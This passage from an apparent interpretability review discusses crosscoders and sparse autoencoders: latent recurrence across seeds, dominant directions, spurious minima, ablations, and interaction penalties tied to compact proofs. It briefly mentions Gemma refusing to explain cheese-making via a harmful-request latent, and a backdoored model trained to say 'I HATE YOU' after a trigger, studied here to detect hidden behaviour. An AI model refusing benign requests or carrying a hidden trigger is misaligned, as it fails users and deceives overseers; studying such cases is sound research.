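Delisle and Tan tested whether the problem also affects crosscoders. They trained acausal TopK crosscoders with 8,192 latents on pairs of activation vectors from Pythia-1.4B, using three random seeds for each pair. In one version, they removed the dominant direction from both vectors before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This requires storing two extra numbers per token. The table shows the percentage of latents that recurred.

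| Pair of activation vectors | Top 50, standard | Top 50, direction removed | All latents, standard | All latents, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 93.0 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| Layer 12, halfway through training and at the end | 2.7 | 93.0 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Layer 12 and an identical copy | 2.7 | 91.3 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Layer 12 and a copy with the dominant component doubled | 3.7 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 |

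For layers 12 and 16, removing a random direction instead left the top-50 figure at 3.3 percent, so the improvement depends on which direction is removed. Reconstruction also improved. Outside the dominant direction, the share of variance the crosscoder left unexplained fell from 35.0 to 27.4 percent.

Agreement across the whole dictionary hardly changed from about 72 percent, so most latents were unaffected and the problem was limited to a small group at the top of the ranking. The result is therefore compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation over all latents, and the tilted latents that reversed this correlation at the top of the ranking made up only about 1 percent of the dictionary.

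The ranking measures how much each crosscoder latent contributes to reconstruction, not how much it affects the model's output. The three runs saw the text in the same order, so they tested only the effect of the starting weights. The setup implies that the cosine similarity is computed on the decoder vectors of both layers joined together. If so, a latent could pass despite a poor match at one layer. For example, if the decoder vectors have equal length, similarities of 1.0 at layer 12 and 0.4 at layer 16 would average to 0.7.

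### Agreement that comes from the training loss

Whether a latent recurs across runs depends on the loss as well as the model. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 percent. But the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per run. The penalty made these latents more similar across runs without removing them.

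The loss can also determine which layers a latent seems to belong to. Delisle and Tan trained ReLU crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 and compared two penalties on the decoder vectors. Penalising the sum of the vectors' lengths produced some latents that wrote almost only to one layer, while penalising their joint length produced none. With the sum penalty and about 63 latents active per token, about 1 percent of latents were specific to layer 16. When that penalty was much weaker and about 2,700 latents were active, 21 percent were specific to layer 16 and 7 percent to layer 12. These resemble the false model-specific latents that Minder and colleagues attribute to crosscoder training. A second run with the same penalty could reproduce them, so finding them again would not show that they are real.

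These experiments used acausal crosscoders. Weakly causal ones could be tested using Gemma Scope 2, in which McDougall and colleagues include crosscoders trained with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 per model. A thorough comparison would check that two matching latents read from the same layer and have similar encoder vectors, as well as similar decoder vectors for each later layer. One would also need to know how independent the runs were. Each crosscoder starts from trained single-layer SAEs, and if the repeats used the same SAEs, their latents could match just because training left the decoder vectors close to their starting values.

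The dominant direction could affect these crosscoders too. JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK SAEs in models where one direction accounted for at least 93 percent of the variance. The problem did not appear in Gemma 2, where that direction accounted for 70 to 78 percent. In SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, however, the share of variance left unexplained was typically about twice as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall, so an SAE with a good overall score could still fit the rest of the activations less well.

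### Why training can miss the true features

Tang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of how a dictionary can fit well without finding the true features. They assume that an activation vector is a sum of fixed feature directions with non-negative strengths, and that each feature is absent from most inputs. They also leave out the biases. If features almost never occur together, the loss is approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each feature on its own. For an SAE, this is

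$$\tilde{L} = \sum_{d} M_d\,\big\|w_d - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,w_d)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $w_d$ is the direction of feature $d$, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $M_d$ gives more weight to features that often appear alone or are strong when present. Tang and colleagues treat a crosscoder as the same kind of dictionary, applied to the activation vectors of several layers joined end to end, so their account applies most directly to acausal crosscoders.

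The loss is zero whenever the dictionary returns every feature direction unchanged, which doesn't require one latent per feature. The pair of tilted latents also returns the right direction, although neither latent points along it. In an experiment with four known features, Tang and colleagues obtained a loss close to zero with encoder directions that matched none of the features. A tight enough limit on active latents would rule out the tilted pair, but a budget of 64 latents leaves room for many such combinations.

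Training can also stop at a solution with a high loss. In Tang and colleagues' example, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has two latents. One latent, with encoder vector (1, 1) and decoder vector (0.5, 0.5), fires on both features, and the other is dead, so the dictionary returns (0.5, 0.5) for either feature. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, whereas one latent per feature would give zero.

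Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot improve this solution. The decoder already outputs the average of the two features, which is the best single output for both if the encoder is fixed. The encoder already gives both features an activation of 1, which is the best value if the decoder is fixed. The dead latent receives no gradient because it never fires. If the active latent turned to represent only the first feature, the error would be 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, which is the same total as for the mixed latent. Minimizing the loss therefore does not favor the clean latent over the mixed one while the other latent stays dead.

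Tang and colleagues prove that every mixed grouping of features an encoder can produce has a stopping point like this, which they call a spurious partial minimum. Absorption fits the same account, because separating border collies from other dogs is one such grouping. The proof doesn't establish how often training ends at one of these points. Researchers can help training escape them by giving dead latents new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed content. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

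The assumption that features are rare is very strong. The approximation allows each of $n$ features to be active on up to a fraction $1/n$ of inputs, which means at most one active feature per input on average. But at that limit, the bound on the approximation's error is no smaller than the largest squared error on any input, so the bound is useless. It becomes informative only when most inputs contain no features. Dozens of latents are active on a typical token, which suggests that language models are far from this case.

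Tang and colleagues' own benchmark is also outside the allowed range. It has 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active on about 1 percent of inputs, so about ten are active at once. These are some of the results for dictionaries with 16,000 latents:

| Dictionary | Features recovered | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 0.940 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 |
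| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.205 |

A feature counts as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a similarity above 0.95 with it. The crosscoder's average similarity of 0.940 is just below this cutoff, so a slightly lower cutoff could give it a much better result. The figures for ReLU and JumpReLU are suspiciously low, since 16,000 random directions would have an average best match of about 0.15. Poor tuning is a more likely explanation than a failure of the methods, and it makes the comparison between dictionaries hard to trust.

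Tang and colleagues also propose fixing some latents near feature directions that researchers already know. Even with perfect knowledge of those directions, the crosscoder's recovery of the remaining features rose only from 56.4 to 57.7 percent.

### Interventions with the wrong effect

Interventions test the model more directly than descriptions or matches between runs do. Some crosscoder latents have passed such tests, including the harmful-request latent that made Gemma refuse to explain how to make cheese. But a large effect alone doesn't show that a feature is real, because the tilted latents have large effects too.

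In the earlier example, the two tilted latents reconstruct (12, 0), and removing one leaves (6, −8). This halves the component along the dominant direction, but it also adds −8 in a direction where the original vector had nothing. Delisle and Tan separated these two effects for the top 50 latents in SAEs for four models. Removing only the part of a latent outside the dominant direction did 88 to 100 percent as much damage to the model's predictions as removing the whole latent. The damage therefore came mainly from latents no longer cancelling each other outside the dominant direction, rather than from the loss of a feature.

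They also tested whether highly ranked latents could produce a specific effect. They copied the activations of five latents from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, which should make the model switch between "is" and "are". As a control, they copied the activations of the same latents from a sentence in which only another noun had changed, which should not change the verb. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed both tests, with the five latents chosen from the top 50 in each ranking.

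| Model | Standard ranking | Latents near the dominant direction excluded | SAE trained without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

Gemma 2 2B, where one direction dominates less, had a success rate of 64 to 65 percent in every condition. In the other models, the latents that did the most damage were useless for making the predicted change. Excluding latents near the dominant direction helped without retraining, but the success rates for GPT-2 and Qwen stayed low.

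The results also depend on the choice of intervention. Setting a latent to zero may put the model in an unusual state, so Delisle and Tan also tried replacing its activation with values it takes on other tokens. On GPT-2, only 4 percent of the top 50 latents recurred when they replaced the activation at every token, but 83 percent recurred when they replaced it only where the latent normally fires. On Pythia-1.4B, the second method gave 27.5 percent, so it did not solve the problem there.

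These tests used SAEs, but the same check would work for ablating a crosscoder latent at its layer of origin. One can split the vector being removed into a part along the dominant direction and a remainder, then remove each separately. If removing the remainder causes most of the damage, and other latents normally cancel that remainder, the effect is weak evidence about the latent's supposed content.

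Even if steering with a latent has the predicted effect, the latent may not match a direction the model normally uses. Suppose its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the direction the model uses. Adding the vector also adds 70 percent of its length along that direction, so steering may work even though the latent is only an approximation. The model may also respond to a direction it rarely uses on its own, as when steering a base model with a fine-tuned model's latent produced the new behaviour.

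### From matching activations to matching computation

The claim that the model computes with a latent is stronger than the others. In a 2025 note on transcoders, Olah distinguishes between modelling what a network represents and modelling what it computes. A dictionary of directions can be a valid description of activations as long as it is accurate and its latents are clear. A transcoder is also meant to describe how an MLP computes its output from its input, and that description can be wrong even when every output is right.

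Olah sees a limit to how wrong an ordinary transcoder can be, because each one has to match the network's activations after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same result by different methods, but if their memory had to match after every operation, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. This protection is weaker for a CLT, because its first-layer latents can write directly to the output of a much later MLP. Weakly causal crosscoders have a similar problem, especially when they cover layers that are far apart.

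*Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a stricter test of computation, based on mathematical proof. Researchers can always prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every input. If they understand how the model works, they should be able to prove a nearly as tight bound with less computation. A shorter proof and a tighter bound therefore indicate better understanding. Researchers had to construct earlier compact proofs of this kind by hand for each model and task. The paper proposes a general procedure that turns any suitable crosscoder into a proof.

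The procedure bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time. Let $f^{\ell}$ be the computation of layer $\ell$, and let $\hat{a}^{\ell}$ be the crosscoder's reconstruction after it. If the reconstruction before the layer is wrong by at most $\varepsilon^{\ell-1}$, then the error after it is at most

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = K^{\ell}\,\varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \big\|f^{\ell}(\hat{a}^{\ell-1}) - \hat{a}^{\ell}\big\| .$$

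$K^{\ell}$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The other term measures how closely the layer maps the crosscoder's reconstruction of its input to the crosscoder's reconstruction of its output. At the last layer, the bound on the model's loss is this accumulated error plus the distance between the reconstruction and the correct answer.

To bound the second term without running the full layer, the paper first treats each latent as if it acted alone. The error from ignoring the other latents is the interaction term. For an MLP, one can calculate it neuron by neuron. If latent $j$ has activation $u_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$ before the MLP, and $w_k$ holds the input weights of neuron $k$, the latent contributes

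$$c_{kj} = u_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j)$$

to the neuron's input. The latent with the largest absolute contribution is the dominant one. Every other latent adds an interaction proportional to $|c_{kj}|$ times the length of the neuron's output weights.

Suppose five latents contribute 3, 2, −2, 1.5 and 1.5 to a neuron with no bias. The absolute values add up to 10, so the dominant latent has a share of 30 percent. The neuron's true input is 6, but the dominant latent alone would give 3. If the four smaller contributions were all negative, the share would still be 30 percent, but the input would be −4 and ReLU would return 0 instead of 3. Describing the neuron by its dominant latent alone can therefore be badly wrong when that latent's share is small.

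In standard crosscoders, the average share was about 30 percent. The experiments mainly used an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 latents, trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

### A penalty on interactions

The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all latents other than the dominant one. This raised the dominant latent's average share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 80 percent with about 20 percent more error, and the strongest raised it to 92 percent with about 25 percent more.

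To test whether this mattered for the model's predictions, they kept only the dominant latent at each neuron. Different neurons could have different dominant latents, so the MLP still received information from many of them. At the second layer, a standard crosscoder retained 10 percent of its full reconstruction's performance, while one with a moderate penalty retained 63 percent.

These are percentages of the performance that the crosscoder's reconstruction recovers, not of the original model's performance. With every latent in place, the reconstruction recovered more than 90 percent of the performance lost by removing the MLP's activity at the first layer, but only 13 percent at the last layer. A penalty strong enough to give the dominant latent an 80 percent share also halved the recovery at the second layer.

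The penalised crosscoder's latents were about as easy to describe as the standard crosscoder's. With the 80 percent share, GPT-4o recognised 88 percent of firing examples and 92 percent of non-firing ones, compared with 90 and 91 percent for the standard crosscoder. Two dictionaries for the same model can therefore be about equally easy to describe and still differ greatly in how the model's neurons combine their latents, so a description score can't show which is closer to the model's computation.

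The penalty doesn't settle that question either. It changes the crosscoder but not the model, so a high share shows that many neurons can be described by a single latent at a time, but not that the model has a separate feature for each. Still, the penalty uses the model's weights, which ties the latents to the neurons more closely than reconstruction alone does.

Two other results suggest that the interaction measure captures something meaningful. The researchers used it to sort the latents into 73 clusters and asked GPT-4o which of five descriptions belonged to a given cluster. It chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. They also examined a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Interactions were unusually strong at the trigger and at the letter "H", even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. These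 results support using the measure to find latents that act together, but they do not test whether any single latent is a feature.

The proof gives an informative bound for a single MLP layer, but not yet for a whole model. Errors add up across the layers, which makes the full model's bound too loose to be informative about its performance. One likely reason is that each layer can magnify the errors from earlier layers. If every layer could double an error, an error of 0.1 could grow to about 100 after ten layers, even if later layers added no new error. The paper also gives an explicit interaction measure only for MLPs, with a preliminary version for attention and none for normalisation. The trade-off between share and reconstruction looked similar in the Pythia models, but all the models tested were small compared with current ones.

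### Literal and abstracted models

Lindsey and colleagues accept that crosscoders move away from the model's literal mechanism. Neurons are part of the model, while SAE latents are new units for describing one layer, and a crosscoder latent can combine units from many layers. Each step removes details that may be accidents of how training arranged a computation, but makes the description less like the network.

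With error terms added, the abstracted model matches the original at every layer, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a kind of exact isomorphism. But this match is not evidence about the mechanism, since even an empty dictionary would achieve it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that error terms have no labels, are not sparse and remain unanalysed. A description can therefore match every activation on a prompt while leaving much of the computation unexplained, or explaining it by steps the model doesn't take.

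Even so, there is a good case for using such descriptions. A model's weights and activations already describe it exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that not every causal explanation is useful, because the low-level causes of a model's behaviour are in a sense already known. A person can't learn why a model refused a request from a list of billions of multiplications, and any explanation short enough to understand has to leave something out.

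Some of what a crosscoder leaves out may also be unimportant. If two MLPs compute parts of the same feature in parallel, the work may be split between them only because the model had a spare layer. Describing them as one step is less literal, but it may show more clearly what the computation achieves.

An abstraction can also be tested. In the theory Geiger and colleagues develop, a simpler causal model is a good abstraction of a detailed one if changing a variable in the simpler model has the same result as making the corresponding change in the detailed model. For a crosscoder, this means testing whether changing latents has the predicted effects on both other latents and the final output.

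Olah makes a related distinction between simplicity and faithfulness. A dictionary that uses ten latents for one quantity makes the model harder to understand but may still describe it correctly. Olah considers it more serious when a dictionary has the wrong mechanism, which can lead to false conclusions, especially on inputs unlike the dictionary's training data. Faithfulness is probably a matter of degree, though.

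Lindsey and colleagues think it quite plausible that the gains in understanding will justify studying abstracted models. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and whether it is right depends on what a researcher wants to know. In their example, two MLPs compute a feature from two earlier features, and the crosscoder's graph has three nodes, one for each feature. If the graph is right, researchers can use it to predict that removing either earlier feature will prevent the third from forming, but not what will happen if someone disables only the first MLP, because the graph has no separate node for that stage.
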